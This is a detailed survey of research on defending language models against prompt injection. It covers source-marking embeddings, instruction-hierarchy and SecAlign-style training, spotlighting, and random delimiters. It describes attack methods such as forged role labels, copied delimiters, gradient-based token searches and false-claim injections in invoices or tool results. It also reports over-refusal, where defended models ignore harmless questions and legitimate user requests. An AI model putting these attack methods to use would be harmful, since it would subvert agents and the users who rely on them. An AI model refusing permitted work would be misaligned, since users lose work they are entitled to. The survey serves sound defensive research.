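A role label occupies a few tokens at the edge of a message, while the hostile text can run for pages. Several researchers have therefore changed the model to mark every token with its source. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for such changes, arguing that current models have a structural weakness like that of computers that store programs and data in the same memory. Engineers needed about three decades of layered defenses to contain the weakness in computers.

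A model begins by converting each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. The same word normally gets the same embedding whether it comes from the operator or an invoice. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, add a second list of numbers that depends on the source:

embedding = *E*(token) + *S*(source),

where the source is the system, the user, outside data or the model's own output. The model learns the values of *S* during training. With ordinary training data, this raised average resistance to planted attacks from 50.6% to 66.4%, and resistance to the most effective attack from 7% to 40%. In a second set of tests, which included attacks in the user's message, average resistance rose by up to 18.7 points. Wu and colleagues tested only models of 8 and 13 billion parameters in single exchanges, and they report limited robustness to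 adaptive attacks.

*ASIDE* instead rotates the embedding of every data token by 90 degrees. It divides the numbers into pairs and turns each pair (*a*, *b*) into (−*b*, *a*), which adds nothing for the model to learn except how to use the difference. The researchers trained six models on harmless examples only. These are the average attack success rates:

| Attack set | Who attacks | Ordinary model | ASIDE |
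|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text | Outsider, through data | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code | Outsider, through data | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StruQ, standard | Outsider, through data | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| StruQ, altered | Outsider, through data | 45% | 36% |
| TensorTrust | User | 45.2% | 36.6% |
| Gandalf | User | 56.1% | 46.7% |
| Purple | User | 73.1% | 70.3% |
| RuLES | User | 72.1% | 72.1% |

The rotation helped against planted attacks and, less consistently, against hostile users, but many attacks still succeeded. In the same comparison, Wu and colleagues' method had almost no average benefit against planted attacks and did slightly worse on three of the four sets of user attacks, possibly because its mark became harder to detect in later layers. Classifiers could separate instructions from data perfectly at the first layer, but in later layers they did about as well as on an ordinary model. With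 the rotation, the separation stayed clearer throughout.

Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, also act on attention, the mechanism by which each token draws on earlier ones. They add a term to the attention score between tokens *i* and *j* that depends only on their sources *r*:

score(*i*, *j*) = *q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √*d* + *B*(*r*ᵢ, *r*ⱼ).

The first part is the usual comparison of the tokens' contents. *B* starts out strongly negative when the model's own output or the user's text would draw on untrusted text, and near zero otherwise. The researchers report that almost no attacks succeeded on four sets of planted attacks, and that the method is robust to attackers with full access to the model.

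But this design discourages the model from using any untrusted text, and an agent has to read the invoice to summarize it. In the training examples, only the injected instruction was marked untrusted, while the harmless text around it counted as trusted. A real application isn't told which line is hostile, so it would have to mark the whole invoice as untrusted. Zhang and colleagues found that the model stayed about as helpful as before on general requests, but those requests don't test whether it can still use facts from a document marked untrusted.

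All three designs depend on the application to mark text correctly. This is easy for an email or an attached file because the software knows where the text came from, and the same mark can guard against instructions injected in an invoice whether it arrives by email or as an attachment. But if the user pastes the invoice into the request, its text would still carry the user's mark.

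## Does training a model to rank its sources protect both paths?

Developers can keep the ordinary role labels and train the model on many examples to give each label the right weight, which takes fewer resources than marking every token. OpenAI does this with its instruction hierarchy, and academic groups have developed a related method that trains the model to ignore instructions in a separate data field. With either method, fixed attacks in tool results succeed much less often. Neither method protects against instructions hidden in an invoice that the user pastes into the request, because both train the model to treat that part of the input as the user's own words.

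### OpenAI's first training examples

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on conversations that contained instructions of different rank. They included both aligned and misaligned instructions because a model that ignored everything below the system message would be safe but useless. To create the aligned examples, they had a language model write a compound request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, and split it into parts. They put the parts in messages of different rank and trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer as if the whole request had come in the highest-ranked message. For misaligned instructions, they generally trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction.

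Some conflicts were between the developer and the user. A language model wrote system messages with rules, such as never giving legal advice, and then user messages designed to get around them. GPT-3.5 was trained on answers that followed the rules, or on refusals when no useful answer was possible.

For single-purpose applications, such as a summarizer, the researchers set a stricter policy under which the model should treat everything in the user message as material to work on. To produce correct answers, they prompted a model with an added warning not to follow instructions in the text. They discarded the cases where the injection still worked and trained GPT-3.5 on the remaining answers, with the warning removed from the prompts.

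For planted attacks, Wallace and colleagues started from existing examples of web browsing and used reinforcement learning to train an attacker model to insert instructions into the search results. GPT-3.5 learned to give the answer it would have given without the inserted text. For this training, they dropped the distinction between aligned and misaligned instructions and assumed that the model should ignore any instruction in a tool result.

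### What carried over in 2024

The researchers left three kinds of attack out of the training data: jailbreaks, attempts to extract a password from the system message, and injections through tools other than the browser. Robustness improved by up to 63% on the main tests and by up to 34% on the attacks left out. Training also worked much better than explaining the ranking in a system message.

Resistance to planted text therefore carried over from web pages to other tool results. The injected instructions in that test were new, but they came from the same attacker model that supplied the training attacks, so the test shows less about how the model would handle a new style of attack than a new location.

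A ranking of sources can't easily explain the improvement on jailbreaks. Wallace and colleagues put the jailbreaks in the system message, which had the highest rank in their scheme, so learning only to rank sources would not have made the model more likely to resist them. The trained model probably also became more likely to resist text that looks like an attack. It did worse than before on harmless requests written to resemble jailbreaks, which fits this explanation.

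### How IH-Challenge works

OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes problems with simply rewarding a model for resolving conflicts correctly. The model may fail because the instructions are complicated, even if it understands the ranking. It may also learn that refusing everything earns a high reward. When another language model judges the answers, it makes mistakes. In one case from Guo and colleagues, a system message allowed only three lower-case labels, and a hostile developer message asked for a capital letter. The model correctly answered in lower case, but the judge ruled that the attack had succeeded.

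Their IH-Challenge dataset avoids these problems with simple tasks and a program as the judge. Training has four steps:

1. A language model writes a task, which consists of a high-priority instruction (for example, to include the word "kiwi" in the response), an empty slot for a lower-priority message, and a short program that checks whether the response obeys the instruction. The researchers test each program on responses that should pass or fail and then review the tasks by hand.
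2. An attacker model without safety guardrails writes a message for the slot. It tries the message on the current version of the model in training, sees whether the program reports a failure, and revises the message until it stops or runs out of attempts.
3. The model in training responds to the final message several times, and the program scores each response.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring responses more likely, and the attacker then works against the updated model.

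The attacker doesn't learn, but its attacks get harder over time because it is probing a model that keeps improving. The tasks have to stay simple even under attack, because otherwise the attacker could win by making a task too difficult, for example by turning a small counting task into one with thousands of words.

To discourage needless refusals, some training tasks have the attacker rewrite a harmless request so that it looks forbidden, and the model loses the reward if it refuses. In one example, the system message protects a secret PIN and the user asks for a made-up PIN for testing. When Guo and colleagues left these tasks out, average robustness rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the score for handling permitted requests fell from 95.0% to 83.1%. Helpfulness on a set of safety-sensitive conversations fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

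### Gains and costs

Guo and colleagues applied this training to GPT-5 Mini. The table shows the main results, with higher numbers better in every row.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness on 16 benchmarks | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Robustness against human attackers | 63.8% | 88.2% |
| Conflicts between developer and user | 83% | 95% |
| Conflicts between system and developer | 86% | 86% |
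| Graduate-level science questions | 83% | 83% |
| Chat responses preferred to those of OpenAI's o1 | 71% | 66% |
| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The model kept its ability in science and mathematics but became somewhat worse at ordinary conversation. That decline matters to a company with a popular chatbot, since most users will never encounter an attack.

The human attackers were 127 paid workers who could revise their attacks as often as they liked. They tried harder against the trained model, averaging 52 attempts per assignment instead of 33, but succeeded in 11.7% of assignments instead of 36.2%. Most targets had 17 people working on them. If each of the 17 had an independent 11.7% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is

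1 − (1 − 0.117)¹⁷ ≈ 0.88.

The true figure is probably lower, because successes are likely to cluster on the easier targets. Still, a model that resists most individual attackers may not withstand a group of them. The researchers also used reinforcement learning to train an automated attacker against a fixed copy of the improved model, and its success rate started low and climbed gradually. Adding a second model that checked each response for violations slowed this climb and reduced human attackers' success rate to 7.1%.

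### From user messages to tool results

A planted invoice arrives in a tool result, so this training helps only if the resistance carries over to tool results from the roles used in the training conflicts. In all four training examples that Guo and colleagues print, the attack is in a user message and targets a rule from the system or developer. Two examples of judging errors have the attack in a developer message, and none of the printed examples has it in a tool result.

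Some resistance carried over. On an internal OpenAI test of injections against agents, robustness rose from 44% to 100%. On CyberSecEval 2, a public benchmark, it rose only from 88% to 91%.

The perfect score is limited evidence because the internal test uses a fixed set of attacks, such as attempts to make the agent send malicious emails. The smaller gain is also hard to interpret because CyberSecEval 2 combines injections in tool results with other conflicts between instructions. So there is good evidence that training on one role can help with another, but how much it helps against a determined attacker is uncertain.

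The pasted invoice is different because its hostile line has the same rank as the user's request. Training the model to protect developers' rules does little to make it reject that line unless the line breaks one of those rules.

Adding more ranks doesn't solve this. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes training with five levels and a heavier penalty for more serious violations. Earlier published methods stopped at three or four levels. Even with five levels, the pasted line would share a level with the request unless the software gave pasted text its own level.

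Better training can make a wrong label more dangerous. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) argues that once software gives text a privileged label, a model trained on the hierarchy will let that text influence it more. Ordinary training data has a similar effect, because the assistant in recorded conversations almost always obeys the system message. If an application copies an attached invoice into the user message, a better-trained model may therefore be more likely to follow instructions that an attacker hid in the invoice.

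### A separate field for data

Instead of ranking sources, the academic methods use two fields, one for the instruction and one for the data, and train the model to follow instructions only from the first. In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) compare the problem to early payphones, which signaled the end of a call with a tone on the same line that carried the voices. Callers could imitate the tone with a toy whistle and get free calls, until telephone companies moved the signals to a separate channel.

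StruQ can keep the two fields separate only until the text enters the model, which reads them as a single stream. The software puts reserved tokens between the fields and deletes any copies of those tokens from the data. It repeats the deletion until nothing changes, because removing one copy can join the characters around it into another.

Training then has to teach the model what the markers mean. Half of the examples are ordinary. In most of the others, the researchers add a second instruction to the data, taken from an unrelated example. In half of these attacked examples, a fake response comes before the second instruction, suggesting that the first task is finished. The correct answer responds only to the instruction in the instruction field. The added instructions are harmless because the training teaches the model to go by an instruction's position rather than its content.

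Chen, Piet and colleagues tested StruQ on versions of Llama and Mistral with about 7 billion parameters. Handwritten attacks succeeded at most 2% of the time, down from as much as 96%, and the quality of ordinary answers hardly changed. Automated attacks succeeded more often. Attacks written and refined by another language model succeeded 9% of the time on Llama and 36% on Mistral. The strongest attack, which used the model's internal calculations to choose its words, succeeded 58% of the time on Llama and 56% on Mistral.

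### Learning from the wrong answer

*SecAlign* (2024) keeps the two fields but shows the model two answers to every attacked input. The preferred answer responds to the real instruction, and the rejected one responds to the injected instruction. Training minimizes this loss:

loss = −log σ( *β* [ log( *π*(*y*⁺ | *x*) / *π*₀(*y*⁺ | *x*) ) − log( *π*(*y*⁻ | *x*) / *π*₀(*y*⁻ | *x*) ) ] ).

The attacked input is *x*, the preferred answer is *y*⁺ and the rejected answer is *y*⁻. An answer's probability is *π* under the model being trained and *π*₀ under a frozen copy of the original model. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the constant *β* sets how strongly the comparison counts. The two models start out identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. The loss falls as training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected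 one.

*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) applied SecAlign to a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, and tested the result on AgentDojo. The model completed 6.2% of users' tasks, compared with 59.8% before the training. SecAlign's training examples always had the injected instruction at the end of the data, and the model had learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In an ordinary agent task, the last instruction is often the user's request. When a user asked for a rent payment to be adjusted based on a landlord's notice, a model trained this way returned an empty answer.

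Meta-SecAlign's main remedy is to put about half of the injections at the beginning of the data. In an otherwise identical training run, this raised the share of AgentDojo tasks completed from 15.5% to 84.5%. The method also uses the original model's own answers as training examples, instead of answers from an outdated model.

| Llama 3.3 70B | Original | SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
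| AgentDojo tasks completed without attack | 59.8% | 6.2% | 84.5% |
| AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% |
| InjecAgent attacks that succeeded | 53.8% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Web-browsing tasks completed without attack | 62.2% | 45.9% | 59.5% |

The large gain over the original model on AgentDojo is specific to this version of Llama, which often failed to produce a working tool call or repeated itself. Other models lost about one or two percentage points on the same tasks. The results in the first three rows also benefited from the test software repeating the user's request after each tool result, but the researchers reached the same conclusion without that repetition.

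None of Meta-SecAlign's training examples involved an agent or a tool. The model learned from general questions with a stray instruction in the data, and its resistance to injection carried over to tasks involving mailboxes, bank accounts and web pages. When asked to rewrite commands without carrying them out, it did so correctly 78.9% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the original model. An agent needs this ability to summarize an invoice that contains a hostile instruction.

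### Hostile text in the instruction field

All of these results are for an attacker who can change only the data. Chen, Piet and colleagues state this assumption in their description of the attacker, and the *Meta-SecAlign* paper makes it too. The low attack success rates therefore don't measure what happens when hostile text is in the instruction field. The training may even make the model more likely to obey hostile text there, since every example rewards it for following that field and none includes a hostile line in it.

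The *Meta-SecAlign* paper excludes attacks by malicious users. It also excludes cases, such as a pasted invoice, where the agent must work out for itself which part of the input to follow.

As with the designs that mark every token, an attached file is easier to protect than pasted text, because the application can put the file's text in the data field.

| How the invoice reaches the model | Instruction-hierarchy training | StruQ, SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign |
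|---|---|---|
| The agent finds it in the mailbox | Covers it, directly or by transfer from other roles | Cover it |
| The user attaches it and the application labels the text as outside data | Covers it, as above | Cover it |
| The user attaches it and the application copies the text into the request | Protects only higher-ranked rules | Do not cover it |
| The user pastes it into a general assistant | Protects only higher-ranked rules | Do not cover it |
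| The user pastes it into a tool that only summarizes | Covers it if the task is in the system message | Cover it if the application puts the user's text in the data field |

The last row follows advice from Wallace and colleagues to developers. A summarizer should have its task in the system message and only the outside text in the user message, so that the model can treat the whole user message as text to summarize. A general assistant can't do this because the user message must also contain the request. A separate input box for documents would solve the problem, but only when users remembered to use it.

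### Did the models learn the rule?

Meta-SecAlign's predecessor had learned to ignore the last instruction instead of instructions in the data. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, argue that such shortcuts are common. They gave models two harmless exam questions in a single prompt and counted how often each model refused to answer. These are the refusal rates for questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects:

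| Model | Defense | First question refused | Second question refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | None | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3 | StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3 | SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral | None | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Mistral | StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral | SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

The defended models treated the second question much as they would an injection, although it was not hostile. On Llama 3 with StruQ, accuracy on the second question fell to 5%, compared with 60% on the first. With five questions in one prompt, a Mistral model trained with StruQ became less likely to respond to each later question. Ignoring a question is a failure only if all the questions are in the instruction field, because a model with these defenses is supposed to ignore questions in the data field. But this behavior closely matches the empty answer to the request about rent, where the model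 ignored an instruction that clearly came from the user.

The evidence for other shortcuts is weaker. Li and colleagues report that adding a single word common in attacks raises refusals of harmless prompts by 40 to 50 percentage points, but their results show an effect that large only for two separate filter programs that screen the input. For models with StruQ or SecAlign, refusal rates on harmless prompts containing such words ranged from 3 points lower to 12 points higher than for the same models without a defense. Li and colleagues also report a loss of accuracy on unfamiliar topics, but nearly all of the figures are averages from the test with two questions, so they may reflect the position of the questions rather than their topics.

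*Meta-SecAlign* reports that changing the position of the training injections removed most of the damage. The shortcut came from a flaw in the examples, which a more varied set can correct. The repair also worked for injections in the middle of news articles, a position not used in training, where the attack success rate was 52.9% on the original model and 0.0% on the defended one. This only partly answers the objection, because researchers can vary only the features they think of. The oversensitivity of OpenAI's 2024 model to possible jailbreaks suggests that hierarchy training can produce similar side effects.

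### Attackers with access to the model

The weights of a model are the numbers it learned in training. An attacker who has them can calculate how each change to a text affects the model's response and search for a string that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions. Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025) attacked SecAlign this way in *May I have your Attention?*, using 40 examples per model. With 20 added tokens, the attack succeeded 20% of the time on Llama 3 and 75% on Mistral. With 35 added tokens, which an attacker can easily hide in an invoice, the rates were 72.5% and 82.5%.

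StruQ did worse. An existing attack broke 28 of 40 examples on Mistral and 23 of 40 on Llama 3. Pandya and colleagues then applied their own method to the remaining examples and broke 10 more on Mistral and 8 more on Llama 3, which raised the total success rates to 95% and 77.5%.

The attacker in these experiments had the unusual advantage of knowing both the model's weights and the entire input, including the user's request, which the sender of an invoice could only guess. The goal was also very simple, to make the model begin its response with a particular word. With only 40 examples, the measured rate of 72.5% is compatible with a true rate from about 57% to 84%. Pandya and colleagues didn't attack OpenAI's models, whose weights are secret, although they consider the underlying defense similar.

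Secrecy can't protect Meta-SecAlign, however, because anyone can download it. Its developers tested it against an attack of this type, which succeeded 47.1% of the time on the 70-billion-parameter model, compared with 98.1% without the defense and 53.8% with SecAlign. They say the problem is not solved.

### Training against stronger attacks

Meta-SecAlign trains a model on a fixed set of simple injections, which may not include the attacks that would work best against that model. *SecOPD* (2026) reports that the standard AgentDojo attacks succeeded only 5.5% of the time against Qwen3.6 27B trained with Meta-SecAlign. PISmith, an automated attacker trained by reinforcement learning, succeeded 94.0% of the time against the same model, though on a different set of tasks.

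SecOPD reduced PISmith's success rate to 9.0%, and its rate on AgentDojo was 4.7%. SecOPD uses on-policy distillation, in which the model learns from detailed feedback on its own responses instead of from a fixed pair of good and bad answers. The defended model scored within a few percentage points of the original on ordinary tasks.

*SecPO* (2026) makes the training attacks stronger, much as IH-Challenge does. An attacker model generates several injections for each example, and the current version of the defended model responds to each one. A judge model scores how well each injection worked, and the best one becomes the starting point for the next round. The final injections become training examples.

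This takes a lot of computation. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with SecPO takes 18 hours on 16 advanced processors, or 288 processor-hours. Meta-SecAlign needs about 4 processor-hours for a model of the same size, on slightly older hardware. SecPO's optimized injections are public, and training on them takes much less computation because the search doesn't have to be repeated. But those injections are the ones that worked on a particular Llama model, so another model trained on them would again learn from a fixed list.

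## Does marking untrusted text help the model ignore it?

Many developers can't retrain a model because they have neither access to its weights nor help from its maker, but they can change the text it reads. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple way to do this. The application visibly alters all outside text, and the system message explains the alteration and tells the model never to obey instructions in the altered text.

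### Three ways to mark a sentence

Suppose the invoice contains the harmless sentence "Payment is due within 30 days." Each form of spotlighting would present it to the model differently:

| Form | What the model reads |
|---|---|
| Delimiters | `<<Payment is due within 30 days.>>` |
| Datamarking | `Payment^is^due^within^30^days.` |
| Encoding | `UGF5bWVudCBpcyBkdWUgd2l0aGluIDMwIGRheXMu` |

Delimiters mark only the two ends of the text, which may be pages apart. Datamarking puts markers throughout the text, here in place of every space, so that one appears at every word. Encoding rewrites the whole text, here in base64, a standard code for writing data as letters and digits, which large language models can read without a decoding tool.

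Hines and colleagues say they don't know exactly why spotlighting works. They suggest that the marks may move the text away from ordinary instructions in the model's internal representation. The marks might instead work by disrupting the attack's wording. If the marks help the model recognize where a text came from, they should help against any wording, but if they only garble the attack, an attacker can look for a wording that still works despite them.

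### The original tests

The Microsoft team generated 1,000 documents, each with an attack telling the model to forget its task and reply with a single keyword. An attack counted as successful only if it completely replaced the task, so a normal summary that mentioned the keyword counted as a failed attack. The team tested text-davinci-003 (a version of GPT-3), GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.

On GPT-3.5 Turbo, between 50% and 60% of attacks on a summarizer succeeded without a defense. A plain warning not to take instructions from the document made almost no difference. Delimiters cut the rate by about half, datamarking cut it to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to 0.0%. When the model answered questions about the document instead, 8.0% of attacks succeeded with datamarking and 1.8% with encoding. The paper's headline result, a fall from over 50% to below 2%, therefore holds on this model only for encoding.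 In the question-answering test, datamarking also got below 2% on the other two models, with 1.0% on GPT-4 and 0.00% on text-davinci-003.

Encoding made GPT-3.5 Turbo much worse at ordinary language tasks, because the model made decoding mistakes and sometimes invented content. These mistakes also cast some doubt on the 0.0% figure, since a model that decodes the document incorrectly may decode the attack incorrectly too. GPT-4 did not have these problems, so Hines and colleagues recommend encoding only for the most capable models. Datamarking did not measurably lower performance on four standard tests.

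### Later tests

AgentDojo includes delimiters as a built-in defense, so later tests on agents have mostly measured delimiters, the form of marking that Hines and colleagues advise against. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) recalculated results from AgentDojo's published runs with GPT-4o. Attacks succeeded 40.2% of the time with delimiters and 25.4% when the software repeated the user's request. A filter that chose the agent's tools before it read any outside text reduced the rate to 6.5%.

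*AgentShield* (2026) tried delimiters on four models, with 512 runs per model in each condition:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without marking | With delimiters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 10.0% | 13.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The increase on GPT-4o mini is about 17 extra successes and could be due to chance. On Llama, successes fell from about nine to one. That drop is harder to attribute to chance, but it is a small gain in absolute terms.

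Newer models already resist most simple attacks, so marking untrusted text can add little protection. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) tested five recent models on 43 attacks found in hidden text on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Four never obeyed an attack, and the smallest, GPT-5.6 Luna, obeyed eight.

Stronger attacks defeat delimiters. In tests for *The Attacker Moves Second*, AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting, but an automated search that kept revising its attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Human contestants found 265 successful attacks against spotlighting and 178 against repetition of the user's request. A common tactic was to present the harmful action as a step the agent had to complete before it could do the user's task. The same kinds of attack worked with and without these defenses.

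*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a formal reason not to expect marking to guarantee security. Let *m* be any marking that keeps different texts distinct, as it must for the model to read them. For every model, there is a possible second model that reacts to the marked text *m*(*x*) exactly as the first reacts to the raw text *x*. If the first leaks data after reading the raw invoice, the second leaks it after reading the marked one. Marking therefore gives security only if the model obeys no marked text, which has to be tested on the model itself. The argument concerns the worst possible model, so marking could still help some real ones.

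### Finding the edge of the text

To mark untrusted text, software must be able to identify where it begins and ends. In the original tests, the software inserted each document into a prompt template, so it had the document's exact position. A tool result has equally clear boundaries because it reaches the application as a separate piece of data. When the agent opens the invoice in the mailbox, the application can mark the whole email body before the model reads it.

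When a user pastes an invoice into a request, the application receives both as a single string, with no marker showing where the invoice begins or ends. Marking the whole string as untrusted tells the model to ignore the user's request along with the attacker's instruction, while marking none of it presents the invoice as the user's own words. The application could use a model to find the boundary, but an attacker can write the invoice to mislead that model too.

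The simplest remedy is to have users attach documents instead of pasting them, as long as the application marks the file's text before merging it into the request. The application can also mark text that a link fills into a prompt, since it can tell which words came from the link's address.

A clear boundary around an attachment doesn't make it safe by itself. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) tested documents that a user attaches or links to, containing text designed to make the assistant save a false memory about the user. Without a defense, the attack succeeded more than 97% of the time on GPT-5.4 and more than 99% on GPT-5.5. Some defenses reduced the attack's success rate, but they worked unevenly across models and held up poorly against adaptive attacks.

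Browsers report a paste as a separate event, so a chat application could also keep pasted text in its own block and mark it as untrusted. The block would include even hidden text that a malicious website adds to whatever a visitor copies. But people also paste their own words, such as a saved prompt or a request they drafted elsewhere, and an agent that treated these as untrusted would ignore its user's instructions. Users may also edit what they paste, and typing a sentence into the middle of a pasted email produces a block with two authors.

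To settle such cases, the application could ask the user, "Did you write this?" Most people can answer that, but few can judge whether a passage is safe. The spotlighting tests above didn't cover paste detection or this kind of question. There is some evidence on a related safeguard, asking users to approve an agent's actions. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) attacked three coding agents that ask for approval before merging new code into a project. A forged record made the agents treat the code as if they had already checked it. The explanation they showed the user therefore made the merge look safe, and approval alone didn't stop the attack. Asking about authorship would avoid this problem if the application did so before the model read the text, because the attacker then couldn't influence what the user saw.

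### Copied marks

An attacker who knows a fixed delimiter can defeat it by putting a copy of the closing mark inside the untrusted text, such as an invoice. Anything after that copy then appears to be outside the untrusted text. Hines and colleagues advise against delimiters for this reason, and say that developers should assume the attacker has read the entire system message.

Role labels are also marks, and most are fixed. Chang, Jun and Lee (2025), in *ChatInject*, put forged labels in tool results so that the attacker's text looked like new messages from the system and the user. These are the average success rates on six open-weight models:

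| Benchmark | Plain attack | Attack with forged labels |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 5.18% | 32.05% |
| InjecAgent | 15.13% | 45.90% |

On InjecAgent, forged labels raised the attack success rate from 0.0% to 57.3% against GLM-4.5 but only from 16.5% to 17.7% against Grok-2, perhaps because Grok-2's own labels are less distinct. An attacker can also forge a whole conversation in which a fake user and a fake assistant gradually agree on the harmful action. This version averaged a 52.33% success rate on InjecAgent.

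Keeping the labels secret gives only limited protection. OpenAI doesn't publish GPT-4o's labels, but forging the published labels of its open-weight gpt-oss models raised the attack success rate against GPT-4o on AgentDojo from 6.4% to 40.1%.

Chang and colleagues tried three prompt-based defenses: delimiters around the tool result, a warning about injections, and repetition of the user's request. Attacks with forged labels still succeeded more often against these defenses than plain attacks did against no defense. Separate detection programs reduced the attacks' success rate, but they deleted the entire tool result whenever they suspected an attack, and agents then completed far fewer of their users' tasks.

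A filter can delete forged labels from tool results, as StruQ does with its reserved tokens, but it catches only exact matches, and models also respond to near misses. When Chang and colleagues randomly altered 10% of the characters in the forged labels, the attacks still succeeded more often than plain ones on all three models they tested.

Data formats have the same weakness. An email tool might return a message as named fields, such as the sender and the body, separated by punctuation. A supplier could write an email whose body contains what looks like a second email, from the user's manager, approving the payment. An ordinary program would process this as one email, but Choi and colleagues found that models often treated it as two, even when the forged punctuation was wrong. Across six models, such forgeries succeeded 31% to 43% of the time in structured data and 33% to 100% in simplified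 web pages. Removing every suspicious character from the untrusted fields stopped most of them, but it also damaged ordinary contents such as web addresses and file paths. On structured data, the models' accuracy without an attack fell from 81–85% to 68–72%.

### Marks the attacker can't predict

The usual answer to copying is to generate a new random mark each time. If a mark has *k* characters, each drawn from a set of *N*, an attacker's chance of guessing it is

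P(correct guess) = 1 / *N*ᵏ.

The chance of guessing a sequence of five characters from a set of 30 is one in 24.3 million. An attacker who planted a thousand guesses would still have only about one chance in 24,000 of getting it right.

Hines and colleagues also recommend placing the markers at random points between tokens. If the software marks only the spaces, an attacker can avoid the markers by writing without spaces. If the application instead encodes the text with a simple code that swaps one letter for another, an attacker can write gibberish that the encoding turns into a readable command. Base64 makes this much harder.

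Choi and colleagues tested a form of this defense by adding a random six-character code to the name of each data field and telling the model to trust only fields with the code. Forgeries in structured data then succeeded at most 3% of the time. The rate was just as low even when the attacker had the right code, so secrecy can't fully explain the result. The instruction may have made the models more careful in general. Secrecy did matter on web pages, where random codes replaced the numbers of buttons and other elements. There, 60% to 100% of attacks succeeded when the attacker had the right code, and none did otherwise.

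The defense was less effective in a full agent. On AgentDojo with GPT-5.2, random codes reduced the success rate of forged data from 49.1% to 28.7%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 86.5% to 83.3%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded added a false item to a list that the agent processed as a whole, such as an extra transaction in an account history. The item had no valid code, but the agent included it in the total.

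### Believing what the text says

GPT-5.2 resisted injected instructions much better than forged data. In the same test, ordinary injected instructions succeeded only 0.2% of the time without added defenses. As with the false notice about the supplier's bank account, a model can ignore every instruction in an invoice and still accept a false claim in it. Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* that current defenses look for instructions, so they miss false claims that contain none.

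*Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for this problem, which counts planted text as an attack if it is meant to influence a decision that its source has no authority to make. In one case, an agent must settle a buyer's complaint about a damaged item. The user tells the agent to take the refund amount from the platform's order record, which lists $899.99, but the buyer's evidence gives $1,074.99. The buyer can describe the damage but has no authority to set the refund. A lie about the damage would instead count as misinformation, which an agent can usually detect only with independent evidence.

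The benchmark has 90 such cases, set in an office, a software project and an online marketplace. The attacker is always a legitimate participant, such as a supplier or a buyer, and writes only in places that person normally controls. The attack changes a detail of the agent's existing task, such as an amount, a recipient or the wording of a message, rather than giving it a new task. For each case, Zhang and colleagues wrote attacks that use up to six kinds of false belief to reach the same harmful result, plus one attack that combines several kinds. They ran all 1,433 attacks on five models: DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

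The table shows average success rates, with examples from the refund case. "Removal" is a version of the DRIFT defense that only detects injections and deletes them. "Tool policy" is Progent, which checks each tool call against rules that a model wrote for the task.

| What the attack misstates | Example | No defense | Delimiters | Removal | Tool policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | Pay the buyer $1,074.99 | 15.0% | 12.7% | 2.4% | 12.4% |
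| The rule for deciding | Policy adds repair costs to refunds | 21.2% | 19.0% | 5.4% | 18.6% |
| The consequences | A smaller refund will cause a bank dispute | 13.7% | 12.0% | 2.7% | 12.0% |
| The available options | The system can't process a smaller amount | 19.0% | 17.5% | 3.9% | 17.0% |
| The meaning of a value | The $899.99 leaves out a repair allowance | 12.4% | 11.5% | 9.5% | 13.2% |
| The current facts | The authorized refund is $1,074.99 | 18.6% | 18.9% | 12.1% | 18.1% |
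| Several of these | – | 21.8% | 19.8% | 14.0% | 18.4% |

Delimiters reduced the overall attack success rate only from 17.0% to 15.6%, and they didn't help at all against false statements of fact. They may have made GLM-5 more vulnerable to one kind of attack. It accepted a false reading of a value in 18.6% of runs with delimiters, up from 7.1% without them, though there were only about 70 runs in each condition. Repeating the user's request after each tool result worked better, lowering the overall rate to 10.4%, but 15.8% of false statements of fact still succeeded.

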